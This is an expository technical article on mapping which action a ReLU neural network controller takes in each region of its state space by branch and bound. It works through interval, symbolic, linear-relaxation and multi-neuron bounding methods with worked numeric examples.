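# Branch-and-bound analysis of which action a neural network controller takes in each region of its state space

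## Neural network policies and the regions where they choose each action

Branch-and-bound analysis maps which action a neural network controller takes in each part of its state space, with a mathematical guarantee. The controller reads a few measurements, such as a position and a speed, and picks one action from a short list. It learns how to pick through training, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). What it learns is stored as thousands of numbers inside the network, which nobody can read as a rule. The analysis computes the map from these numbers.

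Bacci and Parker (2020) posed the task in this form in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* to verify controllers trained by reinforcement learning. To bound the probability that such a controller fails, they first had to divide each set of states into parts where the controller takes a single action.

### From a state to an action

Cart-pole is the usual small example. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for reinforcement learning, documents a version in *Cart Pole* whose state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

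A ReLU network passes the numbers that describe the state through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per action. For cart-pole, Bacci and Parker used three layers of 64 units and an output layer with two scores. This network has 192 ReLUs and, by a simple count, 8,770 weights and constants. They trained it so that each score predicts how valuable its action is in the current state.

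A neural policy is a neural network that maps a state to one score per action; the controller takes the action with the best score. Many networks output probabilities instead of raw scores, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes. If the probabilities come from the usual softmax function, the controller still chooses the same action, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Mapping which action the policy takes in each region makes sense only if the policy has no memory and no randomness, so that the same state always leads to the same action.

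An action's action region is the set of states in which the policy takes that action. When two actions tie for the best score, a fixed rule has to break the tie. Ties usually occur only on the boundary between two regions, but a ReLU network can produce them over a whole area if it gives two actions the same constant score there.

### Why action regions are unions of polytopes

At any given state, each ReLU is either on (its input is positive and passes through unchanged) or off (its output is zero). The state's activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off. When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by one or zero, so the network's layers of weighted sums combine into a single weighted sum plus a constant for each score. Each score is then an affine function of the state, which means its graph is flat. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding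 the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined weights as the product of the layers' weight matrices, after setting to zero the columns that belong to ReLUs that are off.

The states that share a pattern also form a convex polyhedron, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show layer by layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The input to a first-layer ReLU is an affine function of the state, so the ReLU is on when the state lies on one side of a straight line, or of a plane or hyperplane when there are more variables. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, its outputs are affine in the state, so the inputs to the second layer are too, and the same argument applies again. Each ReLU therefore contributes one linear inequality. The set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities is a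 polyhedron, or a polytope if it is bounded. It is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and six ReLUs in two layers. For the pattern on, on, off, on, on, off, the six inequalities reduce to x > 0 and y > x, and the network's output there is −x. Six ReLUs allow 64 patterns, but only seven occur in the plane.

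Inside one pattern's polytope all the scores are affine, so the condition that action a scores higher than another action is a linear inequality. With K actions there are K − 1 of these inequalities, and the part of the polytope where they all hold, so that the policy chooses a, is also a polytope. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) sets this out for classifiers, which pick a class the same way a policy picks an action. The full region for action a is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. Each polytope is convex, but *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) points out that such unions can be non-convex and even disconnected.

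### A policy with two inputs

A very small neural policy shows all of this in numbers. Its state has two variables, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it chooses between two actions:

- score of Left = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- score of Right = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.75

Two ReLUs give four activation patterns, and the diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles of equal area, one for each pattern. In each triangle, the comparison between the scores is a single linear inequality.

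| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Score of Left | Score of Right | Left wins where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 + 0.75 | x2 > 0.375 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 0.75 | x1 + x2 > 0.75 |
| zero or negative | positive | 0 | x1 − x2 + 0.75 | nowhere |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0.75 | nowhere |

Where x1 ≥ x2 (the top row), the policy takes Left if x1 + x2 > x1 − x2 + 0.75, which simplifies to x2 > 0.375. Where x1 < x2, it takes Left if x1 + x2 > 0.75. The two conditions agree on the diagonal x1 = x2, so the two pieces of the Left region join without a gap.

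The piece where x1 ≥ x2 is a triangle with corners (0.375, 0.375), (1, 0.375) and (1, 1), with area 0.1953. The other piece is a triangle with corners (0.375, 0.375), (1, 1) and (−0.25, 1), with area 0.3906. Together they cover 0.5859 of the square's area of 4, or 14.6%. The network chooses Right in the remaining 85.4%.

The boundary between the two actions follows x2 = 0.375 from the right edge of the square to (0.375, 0.375), where it bends and runs diagonally up to the top edge. Because of the bend, the Right region is not convex. The policy chooses Right at (1, 0.3) and at (−0.3, 1), but at their midpoint, (0.35, 0.65), it chooses Left, which scores 1 to Right's 0.75.

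The calculation was short because there were only four patterns. The cart-pole network has 192 ReLUs, so it has 2^192 possible patterns, about 6 × 10^57. Nearly all of these never occur. Cohan and colleagues cite a result that, for networks at the start of training, bounds the average number of linear regions by the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. In experiments, the bound also held during training. For 192 units and four inputs, it is about 1.4 billion. Even counting the regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that an exact count is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. The exact shapes are useful for checking a method on a toy policy. For a trained controller, it is more practical to start from sets of states that are easy to handle and determine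 what the policy does on each.

### Boxes, samples and sound bounds

The simplest such set is a box, which contains every state where each variable lies within its own fixed interval. With two variables, a box is a rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes. Cart-pole's starting states form a box because Gymnasium draws each of the four variables at random between −0.05 and 0.05.

Some policies, such as decision trees that compare one variable at a time with a threshold, have action regions that are already boxes. *VESPA* (2026), a verification method for tree policies, can cut a box of states into single-action pieces exactly because the tree's splits are parallel to the axes. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) deals with neural networks directly, so it cannot rely on such splits. ReLU networks have slanted boundaries. In the two-input policy, no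 finite collection of boxes fills the Left region exactly, because either a box crosses the line x1 + x2 = 0.75 or a sliver beside the line stays uncovered.

Certifying a box means proving that the policy takes the same action at every state in it. Testing runs the network on a sample of states from the box, and a single state with a different action refutes the claim. But testing cannot prove the claim, because the sample can miss a small region where the action differs. For example, take the box in which x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 0.4. Its top right corner extends just past the bend in the boundary, to (0.4, 0.4), where Left scores 0.8 and Right scores 0.75. The Left states make up about one part in 2,090 of the box, so if a tester draws a thousand states at random, there is a 62% chance that the policy chooses Right at all of them.

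Sampling a policy on a grid takes many more points as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for cart-pole's four, and it still leaves gaps. Proving a limit on how fast the network's action scores can change between grid points could close those gaps, but the proof would then depend much more on that limit than on the samples.

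Sampling has an advantage in speed. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) say that sampling methods cut computation time by orders of magnitude when estimating how much of a region violates a requirement, but can miss very small violation rates. Sampling can also give a weaker guarantee. The method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) returns boxes that, with high probability, are unsafe in at most a small fraction of their volume. An exact check of 252 such boxes found violations in two, each over less than 0.05% of the box. This guarantee is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't establish that the policy takes a given action everywhere in a box, and the two boxes with violations would have failed that stricter test.

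A box can be certified with a sound bound, which is a computed limit that the true value never crosses anywhere in the box. Bacci and Parker call such bounds admissible. In the box where x1 runs from −1 to 0.3 and x2 from −1 to 0.4, the sum x1 + x2 is at most 0.7, so Left's score never exceeds 0.7. Right's score is never below 0.75, because a ReLU cannot be negative. This proves, without sampling, that the policy takes Right at all of the infinitely many states in the box.

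A sound bound can be far from the true value. For example, 5 is also a sound upper limit on Left's score over this box, but it is useless because it doesn't rule out Left having the highest score somewhere in the box. If the bounds don't settle the action, the method splits the box into smaller boxes and computes bounds for each one.

### Where an action would be taken, and where the system goes

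The regions of the state space where a policy would take a given action depend only on the network. Which of those states the controlled system ever enters also depends on the starting states and on the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. People sometimes speak of the "reachable regions" of a policy, which mixes up these two sets of states.

A network's action regions can include states in which the controller never has to act. In Gymnasium's cart-pole task, the observed cart position can range up to 4.8 units either side of the centre and the pole angle up to about 24 degrees, but the episode ends once the cart passes 2.4 units or the pole passes 12 degrees. A network still returns an action for a position of 4 units and an angle of 20 degrees, although the episode would already have ended.

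In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) make the same distinction between step-wise verification, which examines a single decision of the policy and leaves out future dynamics, and multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. They consider step-wise verification more mature, but caution that a policy can be robust at every step and still end up unsafe as small errors compound. Multi-step verification also depends on step-wise analysis, because one must know which action the policy chooses in each part of a set of states before moving that set forward by one step.

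The two-input policy has no dynamics yet, so the 14.6% figure measures the Left region's share of the square's area, not how often a controller would choose Left. Every state in the Left region has x2 above 0.375, so the controller would never choose Left in a system where x2 never exceeds 0.375.

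## Bounding the margin between actions over a box

In the box where Left never scores above 0.7 and Right never scores below 0.75, comparing the two ranges was enough to prove that the policy takes Right. Usually the ranges overlap even when one action scores higher at every state, because both scores change with the same state. Subtracting one score from the other and then bounding the difference works better.

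The margin of action a is the best score among the other actions minus the score of a. With s_a for the score of action a,

margin of a = (largest s_b with b ≠ a) − s_a

The margin is negative exactly where the policy ranks a above every other action, positive where it ranks another action above a, and zero where a ties for first. In the two-input policy, the margin for Left is ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.75 − ReLU(x1 + x2).

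A sound upper bound below zero proves that the policy takes a at every state in the box, and a sound lower bound above zero proves that it takes a at none of them. Either way, the box is decided for action a. If zero lies between the bounds, the box is undecided. The policy may change its action inside the box, or the bounds may be too loose. Bacci and Parker sort boxes by these outcomes.

Computing the exact minimum and maximum of the margin would remove the looseness. This would be an easy linear problem without ReLUs, but ReLUs make it NP-hard, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, so no known method is fast in every case. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a method sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if it also never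 answers "unknown". Bounding methods are sound but incomplete, and they differ in how they trade tightness against computing time.

### The action layer

Bounding methods are simplest to run on a network with one output, so Bacci and Parker append an action layer that computes the margin from the scores. They adapted it from Bunel and colleagues, who add layers to a network so that its single output is positive exactly when some property holds. The margin uses the opposite sign and is negative when the policy takes action a.

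With two actions, the action layer is a single weighted sum, with weight 1 on the other action's score and −1 on the score of a. With more actions it also has to compute a maximum. Liu and colleagues write the maximum of two numbers as

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q

In a plain layered network, q would have to pass through a ReLU as well, which would cut it off at zero whenever it was negative. Bunel and colleagues avoid this with a lower bound l on q, computed beforehand:

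max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l) + l

Since q − l is never negative, the second ReLU is always on and leaves its input unchanged. If p = −1, q = −3 and l = −5, the formula gives 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, which is the maximum of p and q. For more than two numbers, the layers take the maximum of each pair, then repeat this on the results until one number remains. A policy with five actions has four differences s_b − s_a to compare, which takes three pairwise maxima in two rounds. This adds at most three ReLUs that the bounds may not show to be always on or always off. Bunel and colleagues found that their methods ran better when the maximum was written in ReLUs than when it was handled directly.

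One can also bound each pairwise margin s_b − s_a separately instead of bounding their maximum. This is better for proving that the policy always takes a. The policy takes a everywhere in the box exactly when every pairwise margin stays below zero, so it is enough to check each one separately, and the extra ReLUs needed for the maximum can only loosen the upper bound.

A single pairwise margin can prove that the policy never takes a in a box if one competitor beats a across the whole box. But different competitors may beat a in different parts of the box. Suppose that x runs from −1 to 1, that a always scores 0, and that two other actions score x + 0.5 and 0.5 − x. Each of these two scores drops to −0.5 at one end of the range, so neither pairwise margin has a positive lower bound. Their maximum, however, is 0.5 + |x|, which is at least 0.5 everywhere. A method that keeps both inequalities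 can prove this bound, because the maximum is at least the average of the two scores, which is always 0.5.

Some policies choose the action with the lowest score instead of the highest. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses networks to score five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right) and picks the one with the lowest score. Flipping the sign of every weight and constant in the last layer turns the lowest score into the highest, and the rest of the analysis stays the same. The margin of a, in terms of the original scores, is then s_a minus the lowest score among the other actions.

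For a softmax policy, the action layer should take the raw scores that go into the softmax as its input, because bounding the exponentials and the division would only add looseness. The difference s_b − s_a is the logarithm of the ratio of b's probability to a's, so a bound on the margin still limits these probabilities if the controller samples its action from them. In a two-action policy where the margin s_b − s_a stays below −3, the probability of a is at least 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%.

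### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer and treats each neuron separately. Suppose a neuron forms a weighted sum of inputs z_k, and each z_k lies between l_k and u_k. The sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights sit at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights sit at their upper limits. With w⁺ for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0), the limits are

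lower limit = Σ (w_k⁺ l_k + w_k⁻ u_k) + constant

upper limit = Σ (w_k⁺ u_k + w_k⁻ l_k) + constant

A ReLU's output never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to both limits of its input gives the limits of its output. The calculation uses each weight twice, so bounding a box takes about as much computation as running the network on two states. For Bacci and Parker's cart-pole network, that is roughly 17,000 multiplications.

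The lower half of the two-input policy's square, where x1 runs from −1 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 0, is a good test because the correct answer is known. The policy takes Right everywhere in this box. Since x2 is never positive here, x1 − x2 is at least x1 + x2, so the ReLU in Right's score is at least as large as the one in Left's. Right's score therefore exceeds Left's by at least 0.75, and by exactly 0.75 all along the edge x2 = 0.

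Interval bound propagation misses this. It bounds x1 + x2 between −2 and 1 and x1 − x2 between −1 and 2, so Left's score lies between 0 and 1 and the ReLU in Right's score lies between 0 and 2. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0 + 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Because this is negative, the box stays undecided. No state in the box produces a margin of −0.25, because Left scores 1 only at the corner (1, 0), while Right's ReLU is zero only where x1 ≤ x2.

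*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the dependency problem with a small steering network whose output is ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), where x runs from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5. The first ReLU ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11, so interval propagation puts the output between 0 and 22. The true range is 6 to 16. Splitting the interval for y in half and taking the union of the two output ranges narrows the computed range to between 2 and 20.

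Splitting a box finely enough makes the overestimate as small as needed. Wang and colleagues prove that cutting each variable's interval into N equal parts limits the overestimate to 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that limits how fast the interval bounds widen with the box. But with n variables this produces N^n boxes, so a tighter bound on the original box can save a lot of computation.

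### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal, a verifier by Wang and colleagues, tightens the bounds by carrying equations instead of numbers through the network. Each neuron has a lower and an upper equation, both affine functions of the state. At a weighted sum, the new lower equation combines the lower equations of inputs with positive weights and the upper equations of inputs with negative weights, and the new upper equation does the reverse. Terms that cancel in the true function then also cancel in the bounds. In the steering example, both ReLUs are always on, so subtracting their equations gives x + 2y, whose range is exactly 6 to 16.

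At each ReLU, ReluVal evaluates the equations over the box:

- If the upper equation never exceeds zero, the ReLU is off and both equations become zero.
- If the lower equation never drops below zero, the ReLU is on and both equations pass through unchanged.
- Otherwise the lower equation becomes zero. The upper equation survives only if it is positive throughout the box. If it isn't, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value, a plain number.

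An unstable ReLU is one whose input can be positive or negative within the box. ReluVal discards the equations at unstable ReLUs, so it does well on boxes that have few of them. In the two-input policy, both ReLUs are on throughout the box where x1 runs from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2, and each has an output between 0.4 and 1.2. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0.4 + 0.75 − 1.2 = −0.05 on the margin for Left, which leaves the box undecided. The symbolic equations reduce the margin to 0.75 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.35, so they decide the box. In the lower half of the square, though, both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal replaces both upper equations with constants and the bound is −0.25 again.

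The number of values stored per neuron grows with the number of state variables. For cart-pole, each neuron has two equations with four coefficients and a constant each, which makes ten numbers, where interval propagation keeps two. Wang and colleagues found that the equations reduced the overestimate by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. ReluVal combines them with splitting along the most influential variable, and rounds every bound outward to absorb rounding errors. It was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier verifier built on a specialised solver.

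### The Planet relaxation

When a ReLU is unstable, there is no need to throw the equation away. A linear relaxation replaces the ReLU by linear lower and upper limits on its output. The version that Bacci and Parker used for their controllers comes from Planet, a verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

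On a graph of y against x, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower sides follow the ReLU, and the upper side joins its end points. No smaller convex set contains the ReLU's graph over that interval, so linear inequalities that treat one ReLU at a time cannot be tighter.

The box limits, the weighted sums and the triangles are all linear, so they form a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Minimising the margin subject to these constraints gives a sound lower bound, because every real state in the box satisfies them. Maximising it gives the upper bound.

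In the lower half of the square, Left's ReLU has l = −2 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x1 + x2 + 2)/3. The linear program's minimum is at the origin, where this limit is 2/3 and Right's ReLU can be zero, so the margin is at least 0.75 − 0.667 = 0.083. This positive bound decides the box and proves that the policy takes Right in half of its state space. The improvement comes from the slanted upper limit. With the looser limit y ≤ u, which Reluplex uses, the same linear program returns −0.25.

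The triangles depend on the values of l and u, and so does the quality of the result. Planet computes these values one layer at a time. It builds the linear program up to a given layer, minimises and maximises the input to each neuron in that layer, and uses the results to draw the layer's triangles. In the cart-pole network, interval arithmetic gives exact limits for the first layer, so only the 128 ReLUs in the other two layers need linear programs, two for each ReLU. The margin needs two more, for a total of 258 per box.

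That is much more computation than 17,000 multiplications, but it can still reduce the total time. Bunel and colleagues ran a general-purpose solver on the ACAS networks, which have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and it was much slower with interval limits on the neurons than with limits from the Planet relaxation.

### Back-substitution with adjustable slopes

CROWN, a family of bounding methods, gets much of the benefit of the linear program without running a solver. It keeps the triangle's slanted upper limit but uses only one lower line, y ≥ αx. This line is sound for any slope α from 0 to 1 (Shmuel and Katz, 2026, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*).

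The calculation starts from the margin and works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. To get a lower bound, replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line.
3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed those ReLUs, so that the expression now depends on the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the state variables are left, then set each variable to whichever end of its interval makes the expression smallest.

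In the lower half of the square, Right's ReLU has a positive weight in the margin for Left, so it gets the lower line α(x1 − x2). Left's ReLU has a negative weight and gets the upper line (x1 + x2 + 2)/3. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ (α − 1/3)·x1 − (α + 1/3)·x2 + 1/12

The coefficient of x2 is negative, so the expression is smallest at x2 = 0. The minimizing x1 is −1 if α is above 1/3 and 1 if it is below. The bound is therefore 1/12 − |α − 1/3|, which depends only on the slope α.

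| Method | Lower bound on the margin for Left | Decides the lower half? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −0.25 | no |
| Symbolic intervals | −0.25 | no |
| Back-substitution, slope 1 | −0.583 | no |
| Back-substitution, slope 0 | −0.25 | no |
| Back-substitution, slope 1/3 | 0.083 | yes |
| Planet relaxation, linear program | 0.083 | yes |
| True minimum | 0.75 | |

Slope 1 gives a worse bound than plain intervals, even though it minimizes the area between the two lines for this ReLU. A tight fit around one neuron doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the margin. Another natural choice is u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Bunel and colleagues take this slope from earlier work by Wong and Kolter and use it for quick estimates. Here it is 2/3, and the bound is again −0.25. The bound decides the box only for slopes between 1/4 and 5/12.

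A program can search for a good slope α by gradient ascent on the bound. The bound is sound for every α between 0 and 1, so the search can start anywhere in that range and stop as soon as the box is decided. In the example, lowering α from 1 raises the bound until α reaches 1/3, where it equals 0.083, the same value the linear program gives.

This search is called α-CROWN. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that α-CROWN's bounds are competitive with those from linear programming and that it runs efficiently on graphics processors. One bound takes one backward pass through the network, each step of the slope search takes another, and a graphics processor can handle many boxes at once. The same procedure gives the limits l and u of each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output.

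### Recomputing the limits after a split

When the bounds leave a box undecided and the search splits it in two, every neuron's input range can shrink. The old triangles are still sound on the smaller boxes, so a program may keep them and change only the limits on the state variables. Recomputing l and u takes longer, but it narrows the triangles and makes some ReLUs stable.

Cutting the lower half of the square at x1 = 0 shows the difference. On the left piece, x1 + x2 is never positive, so Left's ReLU is off and its triangle disappears. The recomputed bound is 0.75, the true minimum. With the old triangles, the linear program still returns 0.083, because this piece includes the origin, where the old relaxation is lowest. On the right piece, the old triangles again give 0.083. Right's ReLU is always on there, and Left's has l = −1 instead of −2, so recomputing raises the bound to 0.25.

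Bunel and colleagues shrank a box step by step around the point where a trained network's output was lowest, and found that recomputing the limits gave tighter bounds. The gain was larger on the deeper ACAS network than on a shallow one. They also tested a method that splits on ReLUs and uses the same relaxation as Planet, but recomputes all the limits at every step. It solved significantly more of the ACAS problems than Planet did, though some of that gap may come from Planet's linear programming solver, which was potentially slower. On the shallow network, the recomputing method was much slower than the other methods.

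Recomputing all the bounds takes much longer as networks grow. It took around two seconds per subproblem on the ACAS networks. On an image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, a single linear program took more than two seconds, so solving thousands of them after each split was impractical. For networks of that size, Bunel and colleagues used the tighter of the interval bounds and the bounds from a backward pass. These were looser than fully recomputed bounds and led to more splits, but each step was faster, and the method often did better overall. Controllers with a few hundred ReLUs are small enough for full recomputation to be practical.

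If the search splits a problem by whether one ReLU is on or off, rather than by cutting the box, back-substitution may not give tighter bounds, because it bounds neurons one by one and can't use the new condition. Akinwande and colleagues describe β-CROWN, which solves this by adding the condition to the calculation with an adjustable multiplier and tuning the multiplier together with the slopes.

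### Bounding several ReLUs together

Akinwande and colleagues describe fast linear bounds on graphics processors, combined with splitting, as the state of the art for checking a network on its own. Their 2026 verifier, CLIPPER, extends adjustable linear bounds to the equations of motion of the system being controlled. But optimising the slopes cannot make the bounds tighter than the triangle relaxation of each ReLU allows. In the lower half of the square, the best slope proves a lower bound of 0.083 on the margin, while the true minimum is 0.75. The entire gap arises because Left's ReLU outputs zero at the origin, while its triangle allows 2/3. All methods that relax each ReLU separately face this limit, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier.

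A multi-neuron bound overcomes the barrier by using an inequality that involves several ReLUs at once. In the lower half, the output of Left's ReLU never exceeds that of Right's. If both are on, Left's output minus Right's is 2·x2, which is at most zero. If Left's is off, its output is zero, and Right's is never negative. Left's can be on while Right's is off only if x2 is positive, which is outside the box. Adding this one inequality to the linear program raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.75, its true minimum.

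Choosing which ReLUs to combine is difficult because a network has a huge number of possible groups. Shmuel and Katz pick only two or three neurons, all from one layer, using a score that estimates where the single-neuron bounds are loosest. Excluding inequalities that involve only one neuron, each linear form they use gives 4 sign combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they stop at three. For each inequality, they compute the constant separately for every on/off combination and keep the weakest, so the inequality holds in every case. Linear programming then uses the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network. On a small example network, this raises the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1, which proves that the output is positive. The single-neuron bounds were too loose to prove this.

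They tested the method in Marabou, a widely used verifier, on 344 questions about whether small changes to an image could shift a digit classifier's output by more than a set amount. Marabou solved 202 of them with its standard single-neuron bounds and 301 with the partial multi-neuron bounds. A version that combined nearly all the neurons solved only 94 within the time limit of almost four hours per question. Of the 71 additional solutions on networks made of piecewise linear units, 65 came from a single network. On easy questions, the standard bounds were often faster.

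The classifiers have 784 inputs, compared with two to five for the controllers discussed here, so the results don't carry over directly. Shmuel and Katz computed the multi-neuron bounds only once per question, before any splitting, then returned to the standard bounds because repeating the calculation would have taken too much computation. Mapping a policy's action regions requires bounding a new box after every split, and their experiments did not test the multi-neuron bounds for repeated use.

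## The search that splits a region until each part is decided

Once a program can bound the margin over any box, it can map where the policy takes action a by bounding one box after another. Bacci and Parker do this with a 16-line algorithm that takes a network, an action a and a starting box:

1. Put the starting box in a queue, and create two empty lists called "sat" and "unsat".
2. Append the action layer to the network, so that its single output is the margin of a.
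3. Take a box out of the queue.
4. Compute an upper bound and a lower bound on the margin over this box.
5. If the upper bound is below zero, the policy takes a everywhere in the box. Add the box to "sat".
6. Otherwise, if the lower bound is above zero, the policy takes a nowhere in the box. Add the box to "unsat".
7. Otherwise, cut the box in two and put both halves in the queue.
8. Repeat from step 3 until the queue is empty, then return the two lists.

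The simplest way to split a box is to halve its longest side, though other rules can finish the search with fewer boxes. The program decides each box using only that box's bounds, so the order in which it processes them doesn't affect the result, and several processors can work on different boxes at once.

### The search on the two-input policy

For the two-input policy with a = Left, the algorithm starts from the whole square, where x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1. Interval bound propagation puts the margin between −1.25 and 2.75. These bounds are exact, because the margin equals −1.25 at the corner (1, 1) and 2.75 at (1, −1). The policy changes its action inside the square, so the algorithm has to split the square.

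The square's sides are equal, so the search can cut either one first. Cutting at x2 = 0 separates the lower half, which the Planet relaxation decides. After that, the search halves the longest side, or x1 when the sides are equal. The table follows the search to one part of the Left region. The bounds come from the Planet relaxation, with limits recomputed for every box.

| x1 | x2 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
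|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1.25 | 2.75 | cut at x2 = 0 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0.083 | 2.75 | never Left |
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.25 | 1.417 | cut at x1 = 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.25 | 1.25 | cut at x1 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.25 | 0.917 | cut at x2 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.25 | 0 | cut at x1 = 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 | −0.083 | always Left |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.25 | −0.167 | always Left |

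In the box where both variables run from 0.5 to 1, the upper bound is exactly zero, so it fails the test in step 5, which requires a value below zero. The policy takes Left everywhere in this box, and the true maximum of the margin is −0.25, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). Right's ReLU outputs zero at that corner. But its input x1 − x2 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 over the box, and the triangle drawn for that range allows an output of 0.25 there, which raises the bound to zero.

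One more cut, at x1 = 0.75, narrows the range of x1 − x2 in both halves. In the left half, the triangle now allows at most 0.167 at the same corner, so the upper bound falls to −0.083. In the right half, the upper bound is −0.167. The program adds both halves to the list of boxes where the policy always takes Left.

### The difference from ordinary branch and bound

Branch and bound usually looks for the minimum of a function over a region. In the version that Bunel and colleagues give for neural networks, the program keeps track of the lowest upper bound on the minimum found so far. It discards every box whose lower bound is above this upper bound, because the minimum cannot be there. It stops when the upper bound and the lowest remaining lower bound are nearly equal. To check a safety property, the program only needs the sign of the minimum, so it can start the upper bound at zero and stop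 as soon as it finds an input with a negative output, which is a counterexample to the property.

On the two-input policy, this search would end at the first box. The lower bound over the whole square is −1.25 and the margin at (1, 1) is also −1.25, so the program has found the minimum. This shows that the policy takes Left at (1, 1), but not where else it does. Continuing with the same rule for discarding boxes would not help. The box where x1 runs from −1 to 0 and x2 from 0 to 1 contains part of the Left region, but the program would discard it because its lower bound of −0.25 is above the record.

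Bacci and Parker therefore drop the global bounds and classify every box. To prove that the policy takes action a throughout a box, they also need an upper bound that holds at every state in the box, whereas the output at any single input is a valid upper bound on a minimum, so a quick guess at a good input is enough when the goal is to find one.

The search has to classify every box, so it cannot stop early, even after it has found many states where the policy takes a and many where it doesn't. An ordinary search for a counterexample can take as much work when the safety property is true, because it has to rule one out in every part of the region.

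### Why the decided boxes are correct

Every label is correct because the bounds are sound. If the upper bound is below zero, the margin is negative at every state in the box, and if the lower bound is above zero, the margin is positive at every state in the box.

The search also leaves no gaps. The queue starts with the whole region, and each step either moves a box from the queue to one of the lists or replaces it with its two halves. The queue and the lists together therefore always cover the region, and if the queue becomes empty, the lists alone cover it.

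Neither argument depends on how tight the bounds are or where the program splits a box. Loose bounds make the program split the region into more boxes, but they never cause a wrong label.

When a box is split, both halves contain the states on the cut. The halves cannot receive contradictory labels, since the margin at a state cannot be both negative and positive. But Bacci requires that the parts not overlap, because counting a state in two parts would make the failure probabilities computed from them incorrect. Overlap would also make the program follow the same states through the dynamics twice. Assigning the states on each cut to only one half avoids both problems.

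### Ties and the precision limit

As printed, the algorithm usually never finishes. Suppose a box contains a state where action a ties for the best score, so the margin there is exactly zero. A sound upper bound for this box cannot be below zero, and a sound lower bound cannot be above zero, so the box fails both tests and the program cuts it. At least one half contains the tied state and fails both tests too. The same happens at every later cut, so the queue never becomes empty, no matter how tight the bounds are.

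Any box where the policy changes between a and another action contains a state where the margin is zero. The margin of a ReLU network is continuous, so if it is negative at one state and positive at another, it is zero somewhere on the straight line between them. That line lies inside the box because boxes are convex.

In the two-input policy, both ReLUs are on throughout the box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. The margin for Left there is exactly 0.75 − 2·x2, and the boundary is the line x2 = 0.375. Halving the range of x2 and then halving its upper part puts a cut on this line. The margin runs from −0.25 to 0 in the strip just above the cut and from 0 to 0.25 in the strip just below it. Both strips include the tied states on the line, so neither is decided. Halving each strip's x2 range again produces one decided strip and a thinner undecided strip next to the line.

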